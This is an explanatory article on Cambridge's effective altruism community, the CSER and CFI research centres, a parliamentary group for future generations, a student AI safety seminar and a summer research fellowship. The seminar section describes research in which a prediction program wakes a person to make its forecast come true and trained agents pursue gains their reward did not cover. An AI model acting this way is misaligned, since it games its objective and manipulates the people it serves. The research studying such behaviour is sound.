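# Effective Altruism Cambridge and the University of Cambridge's AI safety and existential risk researchers

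## The community, the two research centres and the people they share

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) is a community of students and other residents of Cambridge, England. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Part of the movement prioritises existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and regards advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the likelier sources. Two research centres at the University of Cambridge also work on these risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies them in general, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. For about a decade, community members and university academics have met at talks,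 on student projects, and through a summer research fellowship and a course on AI safety.

The four bodies have little in common formally. One is a student society, one is a company, and two are centres of the university. They are easy to confuse because they are close together in the middle of a small city, some people are involved in several of them, and the community's main organisation changed its name in 2024. Whether "EA Cambridge" worked with "the university" on something often depends on which of the four a person means.

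### One community, two organisations

EA Cambridge began as a merger of three groups. *EA: Cambridge Launch Event*, a notice on Talks.cam, the university's public listing of talks, invited people to a party at Downing College where the groups would take a common name. They were the local Giving What We Can group, which encouraged donations to effective causes; the local 80,000 Hours group, which helped people choose careers; and Future of Sentience Cambridge, known as Fuse.

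The notice gives the party's date as Friday 28 April but not the year, which was almost certainly 2017. That date fell on a Friday in 2017 and not again until 2023, when a company with the community's name already existed. The party's organiser, A. Kapila, was also a contact for a talk by Robin Hanson of George Mason University, listed on Talks.cam for 3 June 2017. The 80,000 Hours group's 26 talks archived on Talks.cam run from November 2014 to February 2017, and the speakers included Peter Singer, David Spiegelhalter and Jon Snow. Talks.cam's *80,000 Hours: Cambridge* lists Adam Gleave, Chris Cundy and Daniel Hong as the organisers to contact.

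According to Companies House's register entry, *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC was formed on 30 September 2021, four years after the party. It is a community interest company, a British form for businesses that exist to benefit a community, and it has guarantors instead of shareholders. On 8 May 2024 it changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC but remained the same legal entity.

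Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the company moved its registered office to 53-54 Sidney Street, in central Cambridge, in March 2023. That June, Eve McCormick stepped down as a director and Robert Harling joined the board. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, an undated page from when the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI, which ran the summer fellowship) was still active, describes Harling as director of the Meridian Office and a former community manager of EA Cambridge. If that page predates May 2024, as it seems to, the company took its name from its office.

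No document explains why it changed its name. The certificate of May 2024 is a formality that does not record reasons. Meridian (2024) introduced itself to the wider movement on 9 December that year in *Introducing Meridian, Cambridge's hub for impact-driven projects and people*, which mentions the old name only briefly, after the word "formerly". The rest of the post is about what the place offers. Meridian reported more than 100 members, including students, researchers and think-tank staff, who shared 30 standing desks. It described a large AI safety community alongside people working on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other causes.

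Membership is free because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and effective altruism work since renamed Coefficient Giving, pays for it. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian operating costs* records a grant of £717,807 over three years for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, the office and salaries. Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024) dates the award to September 2024, four months after Meridian's renaming. The EA Cambridge committee had already credited Open Philanthropy with making a significant part of the group's work possible.

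Students, meanwhile, kept the old name. *What We Do* describes EA Cambridge as a student group at the university. Its committee is mostly students, in subjects from law to physics, and one full-time organiser serves as director. The group mainly offers a free discussion course, which the movement calls a fellowship. It asks participants for about two and a half hours a week of reading, discussion and project work. They need no prior knowledge of effective altruism. They start with its basic ideas, then carry out a small research project with a mentor, which they can enter for a £2,000 prize.

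The two organisations are now formally separate, but they still overlap. The student society holds most of its events in Meridian's rooms and invites members to work there on Saturday afternoons. Meridian's public calendar lists both a social for the autumn fellowships, hosted by EA Cambridge, and a course on language models that Meridian runs itself. *Effective Altruism Cambridge*, the society's profile on the movement's main online forum, describes a community of students and non-students. For events before May 2024, "EA Cambridge" can mean the company, the student committee or the whole circle around them, and it is often impossible to tell which.

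### The two university centres

CSER is the older of the two centres. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy* dates the centre's foundation to November 2012 and names three founders: Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. None of the three was a student organiser, and the community that became EA Cambridge did not yet have its name. The document's dates and job titles are more reliable than its claims about impact, because the university submitted it as a case study to a national assessment of research and had a strong incentive to emphasise the centre's influence.

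CSER was at first mostly a plan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Cambridge (England) lecture*, an online notice for a public talk on existential risk, about taking six months' leave from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to work full-time on establishing CSER. He became its founding Executive Director. The centre's remit is to study and mitigate risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. These include AI, but CSER's staff have also published on climate change, biological threats and obligations to future generations.

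CFI grew out of CSER. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced on 3 December 2015 that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had granted the university £10 million. Staff at CSER had developed the proposal with CRASSH, the university's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, but the new centre was to be independent, led and housed by Cambridge. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley as the partners.

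*$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the plan for the centre. Price and the machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani would lead it, with Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The grant would last ten years and fund about ten postdoctoral posts. Long-term AI safety was central to the plan, but the remit was broader than CSER's interest in catastrophe and superintelligence and included nearer-term questions such as autonomous weapons.

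Both centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has its office at 16 Mill Lane. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reported the launch that November of the institute, which also contains a third centre, for human-inspired AI. The two centres still have separate heads. The institute's *People* page lists Sonja Amadae as director of CSER, Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI and Stephen Cave as its academic director.

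### AI: Futures and Responsibility

The two centres shared people long before they shared an institute, and many of them worked in one research programme. AI:FAR (AI: Futures and Responsibility) is a collaboration between CFI and CSER on the long-term effects of AI. Its researchers try to work out how AI might have extreme or lasting effects on society, look for interventions that would improve those effects, and work with governments and companies to get policies adopted. In its *Research themes*, the team describes a heavy focus on the impacts, evaluation and governance of powerful general-purpose systems and of the companies that develop them. An earlier joint paper mapped known AI safety problems onto different research directions in AI. Its authors included Shahar Avin of CSER and José Hernández-Orallo, who has ties to both centres.

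Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme. He was the founding Executive Director of CSER and cofounded CFI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*. Several others have held posts at both centres. The table lists their CSER posts, taken from an undated CSER staff list, beside their CFI posts, taken from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility*.

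| Researcher | Post at CSER | Post at CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Former Executive Director | Associate Director (Research Strategy) and director of the joint programme |
| Haydn Belfield | Academic Project Manager | Research Fellow |
| John Burden | Former Senior Research Associate | Senior Research Fellow and co-director of the joint programme |
| Jess Whittlestone | Former Senior Research Associate | Senior Research Fellow, 2018–2021 |
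| José Hernández-Orallo | Research Affiliate | Senior Research Fellow |
| Matthijs Maas | Research Affiliate, former Research Associate | Associate Fellow |

Not all of these people held both posts at once, and some of the table's entries are out of date. Neither Belfield nor Burden is listed among the institute's current staff. Varsity reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* that Henry Shevlin, the programme's other co-director, has taken a job at Google DeepMind, starting in May 2026.

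### Haydn Belfield's route into the university

Belfield is the clearest case of someone who moved from the effective altruism movement into these centres. In an interview with CSER, Belfield traced an interest in the subject to a Christmas present in 2003, Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*. Belfield went on to study politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, then took a first job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, which was then a small start-up. According to CSER's biography, Belfield was CEA's first Development Director.

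Before joining CSER, Belfield spent some years in Parliament working for Labour MPs, and also worked on the Scottish and European referendum campaigns and the 2015 general election. In 2016 Belfield worked part-time at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford and co-wrote *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report for the Finnish government. The University of Cambridge's case study credits CSER with inspiring the Finns to commission that report, so Belfield was already working close to the centre.

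Later in 2016 CSER advertised for an Academic Project Manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research. Belfield applied and started in January 2017, a date the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* also gives. Alongside this job he was affiliated with CFI, first as an Associate Fellow. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* gives his later title as Research Fellow and lists him as co-chair of a project on the global politics of AI.

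Belfield's career is good evidence that experience in an EA organisation could count towards a university job in existential risk, since CSER wanted fundraising skills and a development director's work is largely fundraising. It reveals little about EA Cambridge, because every EA post Belfield held before 2017 was in Oxford. If the launch party did take place in April 2017, Belfield had already been at CSER for three months before EA Cambridge existed under that name. Belfield also reports getting the CSER job through an advertisement.

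### Direct dealings between EA Cambridge and CFI

Very few joint activities between EA Cambridge and CFI are documented, even though the centres share many people. Most of the activities that appear to be joint are not.

The warmest praise for effective altruism from anyone at CFI dates from the centre's announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced it on the movement's forum, in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, and closed by thanking the community for its financial and intellectual support of work on existential risk, saying this support had "made a huge difference" over the previous two years. The nearly identical text that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, does not include these thanks. Ó hÉigeartaigh was thanking the movement at large, and signed as head of CSER. CFI's £10 million came from the Leverhulme Trust, not from EA donors.

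Talks add little evidence of links with CFI. In October 2016 Fuse, one of the groups that merged into EA Cambridge, held an evening at Jesus College on humanity's greatest threats and how to help tackle them. The speakers, according to *Future of Sentience Cambridge* on Talks.cam, were Jess Whittlestone, Martin Rees, Edward Perello and Catherine Rhodes. Rees and Rhodes were at CSER, and Whittlestone worked at CFI only from 2018. No speaker in the 80,000 Hours group's 26 talks is listed with a CFI affiliation, but most of the talks predate the centre's first research posts and many speakers are listed without any affiliation.

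One CFI researcher mentored young researchers in a programme with roots in this community. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) lists Lorenzo Pacchiardi, a research associate at CFI who works on evaluating what AI systems can do, in its *2024 Mentors*. But ERA is the separate non-profit project that took over CERI's summer fellowship, so his mentoring links CFI to ERA rather than directly to EA Cambridge. No public record shows CFI hiring anyone from EA Cambridge, or the two running a programme together.

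On its events page, CSER invited readers to join EA Cambridge for an hour's fireside chat with SJ Beard, a senior researcher at the centre, and encouraged them to challenge Beard's ideas. The Talks.cam list *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 16 Mill Lane* has one archived entry, a career workshop "with Effective Altruism", but it is not clear which EA group ran it. Nandini Shiralkar, the executive director of ERA, spoke on a panel about personal routes into the field at CSER's *Existential Risk Dialogues*, part of the 2024 Cambridge Festival. Belfield chaired and was billed as CSER's project manager, with no mention of his CFI fellowship.

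## Student projects with university researchers, 2016 to 2019

Beth Barnes founded Fuse while studying computer science at Cambridge. Fuse organised the October 2016 evening at Jesus College with Martin Rees and Catherine Rhodes of CSER. In *Beth Barnes*, CSER describes Fuse as a student society for improving the long-run future.

Of the student projects that involved university researchers before 2020, that evening has the strongest tie to EA Cambridge, because Fuse later merged into the group. Some of the society's people also seem to have stayed on. Besides A. Kapila, Talks.cam's *Future of Sentience* lists Eve McCormick as a contact for the society's talk by Robin Hanson, and a director of EA Cambridge's company later had the same name. But Talks.cam lists the evening as only an hour and a half long, and no source records who paid for it. Two longer projects, with much weaker ties to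 EA Cambridge, began in the autumn of 2017.

### A parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a group of MPs and members of the House of Lords who meet to discuss a particular topic. APPGs have formal status in Parliament but no formal powers or funding, as the APPG for Future Generations explained in its first impact report, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. To keep its status, an APPG must hold events for parliamentarians and maintain a list of members. A secretariat does this work, and Cambridge students made up the first secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations.

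The idea came from a student paper that Natalie Jones, then a PhD student and a research affiliate of CSER, wrote with Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan. CSER researchers supervised the work, according to the University of Cambridge. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024 reprint of the 2018 original) argues that governments neglect catastrophic risks because they have little incentive to reduce them. A country that spends money on preventing a global catastrophe bears the cost itself, but the benefits go to the whole world, including many people who do not exist yet and so cannot vote.

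The paper compares institutions in six countries that had tried to correct this. Hungary had one of the strongest, a commissioner for future generations who, from 2008, investigated citizens' complaints about the environment and took more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully. Within four years, a new constitution drafted by the incoming Fidesz party had stripped the office of most of its powers. Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993, longer than any of the others. Its 17 members of parliament can research and advise but can do little to intervene in legislation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the committee survived because it had enough power to have an effect without provoking a serious challenge.

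They recommended, among other things, that the British government be required to describe the long-term risks of each bill in the explanatory note published with it. They also recommended an all-party parliamentary group, which might eventually be replaced by a formal select committee.

The APPG existed by October 2017, before the paper was published, and launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER (2018) reported that Daniel Zeichner MP chaired it and that 17 other MPs and peers, including Rees, had joined. Jones was one of at least two coordinators of the secretariat. CSER hosted the secretariat, and Rees and the centre's staff continued to support it after the students left.

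Students and other volunteers ran the group for about a year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 parliamentarians on its list and was holding an event roughly every three months, attended by many outside guests but few parliamentarians. Grants then paid for two part-time staff, Sam Hilton for four days a week and Caroline Baylon for one. The list grew to 75 members by April 2020, and *Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gives a count of 108 for June 2021.

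The first 15 months with paid staff cost about £38,000. The APPG for Future Generations named the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders for that period. The last two also funded the following 13 months, which cost £63,500. CSER contributed in kind, mostly through Haydn Belfield's time. No source gives a budget for the period when students ran the group.

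In its first report, the secretariat said that the group had not yet changed any UK policy or law. It claimed one significant success, persuading the House of Lords, with Rees's help, to set up a year-long committee on how the country assesses and manages risk.

### The July 2018 meeting on AI safety

The students' secretariat was still running the group when it held a meeting in Parliament on 19 July 2018 titled "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?" The meeting was part of a series on managing technological risks. Several of the series' speakers came from CSER, as did SJ Beard, who wrote the final report. Rees chaired the meeting and asked the audience to think about how AI would look from the 22nd century.

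The speakers disagreed, according to CSER's account of the evening. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had worked in Barack Obama's White House, expected AI to remain narrow, with each system intelligent only within a specific domain. On this view, progress would be broadly linear, with no sudden take-off, and the danger was that people might build systems too complex to understand or secure, or use AI for war, surveillance and social control. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath was mainly concerned with inequality, and argued that AI would make individual workers easier to replace and raise demand for skilled jobs that not everyone could do.

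Nick Bostrom thought there was a very real chance of a superior general AI within a few decades. Policymakers would then have to keep such systems under human control and prevent countries from racing to build them. They would also have to ask whether the systems could be harmed, since computers might deserve moral standing sooner than people expect.

Shahar Avin, the speaker from CSER, discussed what a government could regulate. Avin thought controls on algorithms were very unlikely to work, because ideas spread. Hardware was a better target, since computing power is unevenly distributed around the world, but governments knew too little about how people were using it. Governments could also regulate data, or try to influence how AI engineers are educated and employed.

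### Who created the group

CSER's 2018 news items give students most of the credit for creating the APPG. The item on the launch describes the group as "created by Cambridge students", and the one on the July meeting adds that the students worked with CSER researchers. Brian and Hilton similarly write that students set the group up with CSER's support. The University of Cambridge, however, told the national research assessment that "CSER researchers created that APPG", in collaboration with MPs and peers.

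An editors' note to the reprinted paper credits its lead author, Jones, with working to establish the group. Beard lists establishing it among other policy work in *SJ Beard*, a biography for the Foresight Institute.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe Jones, who was both a student and a CSER affiliate in 2017. CSER employed Jones as a research associate from October 2019, so by the time of the assessment the university could call Jones a CSER researcher with only slight exaggeration. But this does not account for the other students. The university also quotes a testimonial from the group's coordinator, who wrote that the group would not exist without CSER's research on representing future generations. This is a claim about the research, which was the students' paper, and it does not account for the other students either.

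The 2018 version is the most credible. It is the earliest, and it comes from CSER, which had no obvious reason to give away credit that belonged to its own staff. The university's version comes from a document written to show the centre's influence. Hilton, who did not found the group and so had less of a stake in the question, also credited the students. CSER still helped substantially. Its researchers supervised the paper, it hosted the secretariat, and one of its founders was among the group's first members.

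None of these accounts mentions EA Cambridge, and no source says that Jones, O'Brien or Ryan belonged to it, so any part it played in founding the group is undocumented. The wider effective altruism movement did play a part, but the evidence concerns the later period, when its organisations helped to pay the staff.

### The Engineering Safe AI seminar

Also in October 2017, a seminar on technical AI safety began meeting in the university's Department of Engineering. It covered how to design AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* announced weekly meetings, each with a short presentation of a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind or academia, followed by discussion. The organisers hoped the seminar would lead to research collaborations. The group met in the seminar room of the Computational and Biological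 Learning Lab (CBL), the department's machine learning group.

A year later the seminar had become a reading group with free pizza. Participants read the material in the room from 5:00, and at 5:30 a discussion leader took them through it. They needed only a basic understanding of machine learning. Talks.cam's *Motivation for this group, Goodhart's Law* (2018) states that the aim was for people to learn about existing work and "eventually contribute to the field". The same series includes a launch event for "a new series of AI safety meetups", with a talk by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The notice is undated, but it says reading groups will follow, which fits the autumn of 2018.

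The Talks.cam archive for *Engineering Safe AI* lists 38 talks, and the last one shown is from June 2019. A few were public lectures outside the department. For one of these, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* (Talks.cam, 2019), Jade Leung came from Oxford to St John's College to discuss governments and technology companies. Most of the talks were small technical sessions, which varied a good deal in what they required of people.

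On 17 October 2018, James Bell led an introductory session on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem matters for AI because engineers train systems to score well on a measure of what they want, and a system can score well without doing what they want. The reading included two recent papers on AI and a 1975 article by Steven Kerr on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

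Barnes, by then listed at the university's Computer Lab, had led a more speculative session on 24 January 2018. Talks.cam's *Amplification and dialogue as mechanisms for safe advanced AI* (2018) describes amplification as starting with a trusted core system and increasing its capabilities while keeping it safe. Paul Christiano and OpenAI's safety team had been developing the idea. The group had previously discussed other methods, including learning from human preferences and designing agents that people can safely interrupt.

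On 8 May 2019 Paolo Bova presented a paper by David Krueger, who later came to CBL, and three co-authors. The paper is about meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Talks.cam's *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019) gives the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, so it starts waking them when they try to sleep in. This makes its prediction come true, but nobody asked it to change the person's behaviour. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with population-based training, a form of meta-learning, learned to act for later gains even though their reward covered only the short term. The researchers could remove this behaviour by swapping the agents' environments during training.

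The seminar's organiser, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, was a PhD student in the same machine learning group. Talks.cam lists 11 talks by Garriga-Alonso, on subjects from logical induction to ways of stopping an AI from causing side effects. In a profile on the group's website, Garriga-Alonso named Carl Rasmussen as supervisor and said the Department of Engineering funded the PhD. The thesis research was on other topics in machine learning, but Garriga-Alonso was also interested in aligning AI with human values.

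CBL's only documented contribution to the seminar is therefore its room. The notices do not name any of the lab's professors as an organiser, record who bought the pizza, or mention EA Cambridge. Garriga-Alonso has commented on the effective altruism movement's main forum, as the profile *Adrià Garriga Alonso* shows, but that is not evidence of a role in the Cambridge group. Barnes founded one of the societies that became EA Cambridge, which is a closer connection but does not show that the community ran the seminar.

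### The later careers of Barnes and Garriga-Alonso

Both later worked full-time in AI safety. Neither one's professional biography mentions the seminar, and both were already interested in the subject when they took part, so it is hard to know how much difference the seminar made.

Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to forecast progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, Barnes helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Barnes also worked there on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Amplification, the subject of the 2018 session, is one proposed solution. Barnes then founded METR, an organisation that tests what generative AI models can do,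 and became its chief executive.

Barnes's ties to CSER also outlasted the student society. CSER's page on Barnes lists *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a report on how developers can support claims about their systems with evidence others can verify. Its many other authors included Krueger and CSER's Avin, Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

While the seminar was running, Garriga-Alonso was also organising outside Cambridge. According to FAR.AI's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he helped organise a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR 2019, a major conference in the field. The workshop's subtitle, "Specification, Robustness and Assurance", matches that of a DeepMind article the Cambridge group had read the previous October.

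After the PhD, Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, first at Redwood Research and then at FAR.AI. In one project there, researchers examined a network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and found that it held an internal plan from which they could predict its moves about 50 steps ahead.

Garriga-Alonso, the former organiser of Engineering Safe AI, is now an independent researcher and a mentor for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In a MATS profile, Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is "basically solved" for current models, and that the remaining problems are conflict between groups of people and their AIs, and future models that might not stay aligned as they keep learning after release.

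## The summer research fellowship and its academic mentors

By 2022, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) was paying students £5,600 to spend the summer in Cambridge researching existential risk. Researchers from CSER mentored some of the fellows. Nandini Shiralkar founded CERI, which dates from April 2021 according to Shiralkar's *Announcing ERA* (2022). Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) describes Shiralkar as a student at the college. CERI was therefore a student's project, like the parliamentary group, but it soon had far more money.

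### How the 2022 fellowship worked

Anyone could apply, but CERI expected the fellowship to be most useful to students and people early in their careers, and particularly encouraged undergraduates. Fellows spent ten weeks in Cambridge between July and September. On top of the stipend, they received a room in a college, food, travel expenses and a desk. Each met weekly with a mentor who worked in a related field. The research could be technical, philosophical or about policy, as long as it bore directly on existential risk. CERI thought even an "incredibly successful" project would only slightly reduce the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. It also wanted fellows to find out whether the work suited them.

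CERI offered mentors £40 an hour. Researchers could volunteer through CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* without committing themselves, and CERI would then send them a list of fellows with similar interests. The summer ended with a symposium where fellows presented their work.

Shiralkar counted more than 650 applications for about 24 places, or roughly 27 for each place. More than 60% of the fellows were undergraduates.

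Most of the known funding came from Open Philanthropy, which granted CERI $509,543 for the summer programme in March 2022. The EA Forum wiki puts Open Philanthropy's total at nearly $750,000 by that July. The published grant does not account for the difference.

### CERI's ties to EA Cambridge

The clearest tie is through staff. Olivia Benoit sat on EA Cambridge's committee while "primarily" running CERI, though the committee page is undated, so she may have started running CERI only after the 2022 fellowship. Robert Harling of the Meridian Office also helped EA Cambridge. Both later worked for ERA, the fellowship's next organiser, which listed Harling as associate director and Benoit as programme manager.

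Open Philanthropy funded EA Cambridge and the fellowship through separate grants. It awarded the fellowship's money to CERI and then to ERA, and no source records EA Cambridge paying for any of it. By 2023 ERA was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established body lets a project operate under its legal status and handles the project's money.

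CERI promised fellows a desk at "our office in central Cambridge" without naming the building. EA Cambridge used the Meridian Office, but no source confirms that this was the office CERI meant. Shiralkar described CERI as a project at the university, and no source credits EA Cambridge with founding it.

### The projects that CSER mentored

CSER published an account of three projects from 2022 that its researchers and affiliates had mentored. Two of them were about AI.

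Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney worked with Lalitha Sundaram on DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. Synthesis was becoming cheaper, laboratories could increasingly make DNA on their own benches, and long sequences were getting easier to assemble from fragments of about 50 base pairs. These changes help people develop vaccines and drugs, but they could also help someone recreate an eliminated virus such as smallpox. Pálya and Delaney asked whether existing screening guidance was technically feasible. They compared screening against lists with newer methods that use machine learning to predict what a sequence does. They wrote a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review paper when CSER published its account.

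Catherine Brewer's project, with Cecil Abungu, examined how AI might change state surveillance over the next 15 years. Brewer used earlier technologies and past changes in surveillance as case studies, then considered how surveillance might affect existential risk. Brewer also examined how far technical solutions could soften the commonly assumed trade-off between privacy and the benefits of state surveillance, and whether this should change the moral assessment of surveillance.

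Peter Rautenbach worked with Haydn Belfield, who had worked at EA organisations and in Parliament before joining CSER. The project drew on nuclear risk and AI safety research to study machine learning in nuclear command and control, especially in early-warning systems. Machine learning could give commanders fast and accurate information, but it could also worsen the old problem of false alarms in ways that operators would find hard to detect. Rautenbach recommended that governments update nuclear policy accordingly, fund more research and train operators to understand the technology's limits.

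Two of these four fellows now work in AI policy or its funding. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Delaney at the Institute for AI Policy & Strategy, a different field from DNA screening, and Brewer at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Before that job, Brewer went on to a summer fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and led the governance team of a student AI safety group at Oxford. Neither Pálya nor Rautenbach is on ERA's list, but it covers only some of the alumni who work on risks from advanced AI.

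After Sarah Weiler's fellowship project on ways to reduce nuclear risk, staff at CSER and ALLFED, another organisation in the field, approached Weiler about a joint project. Weiler told ERA that this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. Weiler later became a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on early warning of conflict.

### What the 2022 fellows reported

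CERI and two similar fellowships, at Stanford and in Switzerland, jointly surveyed their fellows at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least once but only 20 answered all three times. To keep the answers anonymous, the organisers asked each fellow to make up a code and reproduce it later. Not everyone managed this, so the organisers could match only 25 people's final answers with their first ones.

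At the start of the summer, fellows estimated on average that they had about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to existential risk. That estimate did not rise over the summer, and on average they did not become more comfortable with the idea of taking on a long research project. They rated their gain in research skills slightly above what they would expect from an academic internship of the same length, and they valued the contacts they made.

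These are self-assessments, and nobody surveyed the rejected applicants for comparison. Still, the flat career estimates suggest that the fellowships mostly selected people who had already made up their minds. Shiralkar acknowledged that CERI, with so many applicants, might have filtered for previous engagement with existential risk.

### The move to ERA and the long application form

In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that ERA would take over the fellowship and that CERI would go back to being a university student group. One reason for the new name was that SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI already existed, and Shiralkar was tired of explaining which one CERI was. Chris Leong, a commenter, preferred to keep "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar replied that under the new name ERA could run programmes elsewhere, and that the 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge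 Fellowship.

Another commenter, Rina, complained about the application form. With 650 applications for 24 places, a long form took up a lot of many people's time, and Rina believed that most of them got no feedback. Rina suggested a short first stage to filter applicants. Moritz von Knebel, who had been through the process, disagreed. He said that writing a proposal had forced him to turn a vague idea into a research question, which he would have found worthwhile even if CERI had rejected him. Shiralkar similarly defended the form, saying that CERI had designed it partly to help applicants explore the field and that several had said they learned something from it.

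ERA's figures from the next round support Rina's view. ERA had told applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 successful applicants who answered a survey spent 6.8 hours on average, and one spent 20. Nine thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right, though people who won a place are likely to be forgiving. If all 556 applicants averaged 6.8 hours, they spent nearly 3,800 hours in total. ERA called the two-hour guidance a mistake and said it should shorten the form slightly. It had also given feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked for it.

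Those 556 people submitted 631 applications, because some applied in more than one subject. ERA interviewed 80 and accepted 31, about ten more than planned, by allowing some fellows to take part remotely. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a £661,720 grant for the programme, and Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) dates the grant to January 2023.

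### CSER's speakers in 2023 and the criticism of the field

CSER's staff did much of the teaching in 2023. The eight-week fellowship had 34 speaker events. ERA opened it with a two-day workshop for fellows, some of whom had never studied existential risk. People from CSER gave six of the workshop's eight talks. Sundaram spoke on governance, SJ Beard on the field's history, ethics and methods, and Lara Mani on how to do a literature review. Luke Kemp gave a talk called "Agents of Doom" and another, with Mani, on forecasting methods. Four more people from CSER spoke later in the summer, on climate change, nuclear risk and whether to pause AI. ERA listed no speaker as being from CFI.

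Kemp was a pointed choice, because in 2021 he and Carla Zoe Cremer had written "Democratising Risk", which criticised the most influential approach to studying existential risk, including much of the work that effective altruists favour. They called it the "techno-utopian approach" and argued that it ties the study of human extinction to a moral outlook which holds that the great loss from extinction would be a vast, technologically advanced future. They thought this outlook was a poor basis for decisions that affect everyone, because few people hold it. They also argued that the approach defines its terms loosely, neglects what other fields know about assessing risk, and can be used to justify dangerous measures in the name of preventing catastrophe. They wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, and they wanted a more diverse field with more democratic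 control over its policy recommendations.

One reply is that people can worry about extinction without having a utopian outlook. Shiralkar made such a case for the field, which Trinity College published in 2023, arguing that even a small chance of losing all of humanity is significant enough that some people should work on it. Shiralkar was not answering the paper, but the argument weakens the charge that the field depends on an unusual morality. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about democracy, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about what a government may do to prevent it and who should decide.

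ERA told fellows that it had no official line on most questions, that they did not have to support effective altruism, and that they should challenge the speakers, some of whom belonged to the movement and some of whom were critical of it. One fellow, Ximena, compared the field with disaster research and found that existential risk researchers concentrated on the hazards themselves, while disaster researchers paid more attention to how a hazard affects vulnerable groups. This was close to one of Cremer and Kemp's conclusions.

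Fellows rated their gain in knowledge at an average of 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. Many wanted more training in methods. They were also unhappy with how late ERA had organised things. One fellow rated the quality of the events at 9 and their organisation at 2.

### The narrowing to AI

Nearly half of the 2023 applications were for the two AI streams. The rest were for climate change, biosecurity, nuclear risk and other subjects, which ERA dropped the following year. ERA (2024) announced a fellowship on AI safety and governance alone, in collaboration with CSER, CFI and the Krueger AI Safety Lab, David Krueger's research group at Cambridge.

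The amount of the next grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives £809,000, or about $832,814, which would make a pound worth little more than a dollar. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance* has a version of the record updated in April 2025 that gives £611,738, or about $767,585, and these two figures are consistent with each other.

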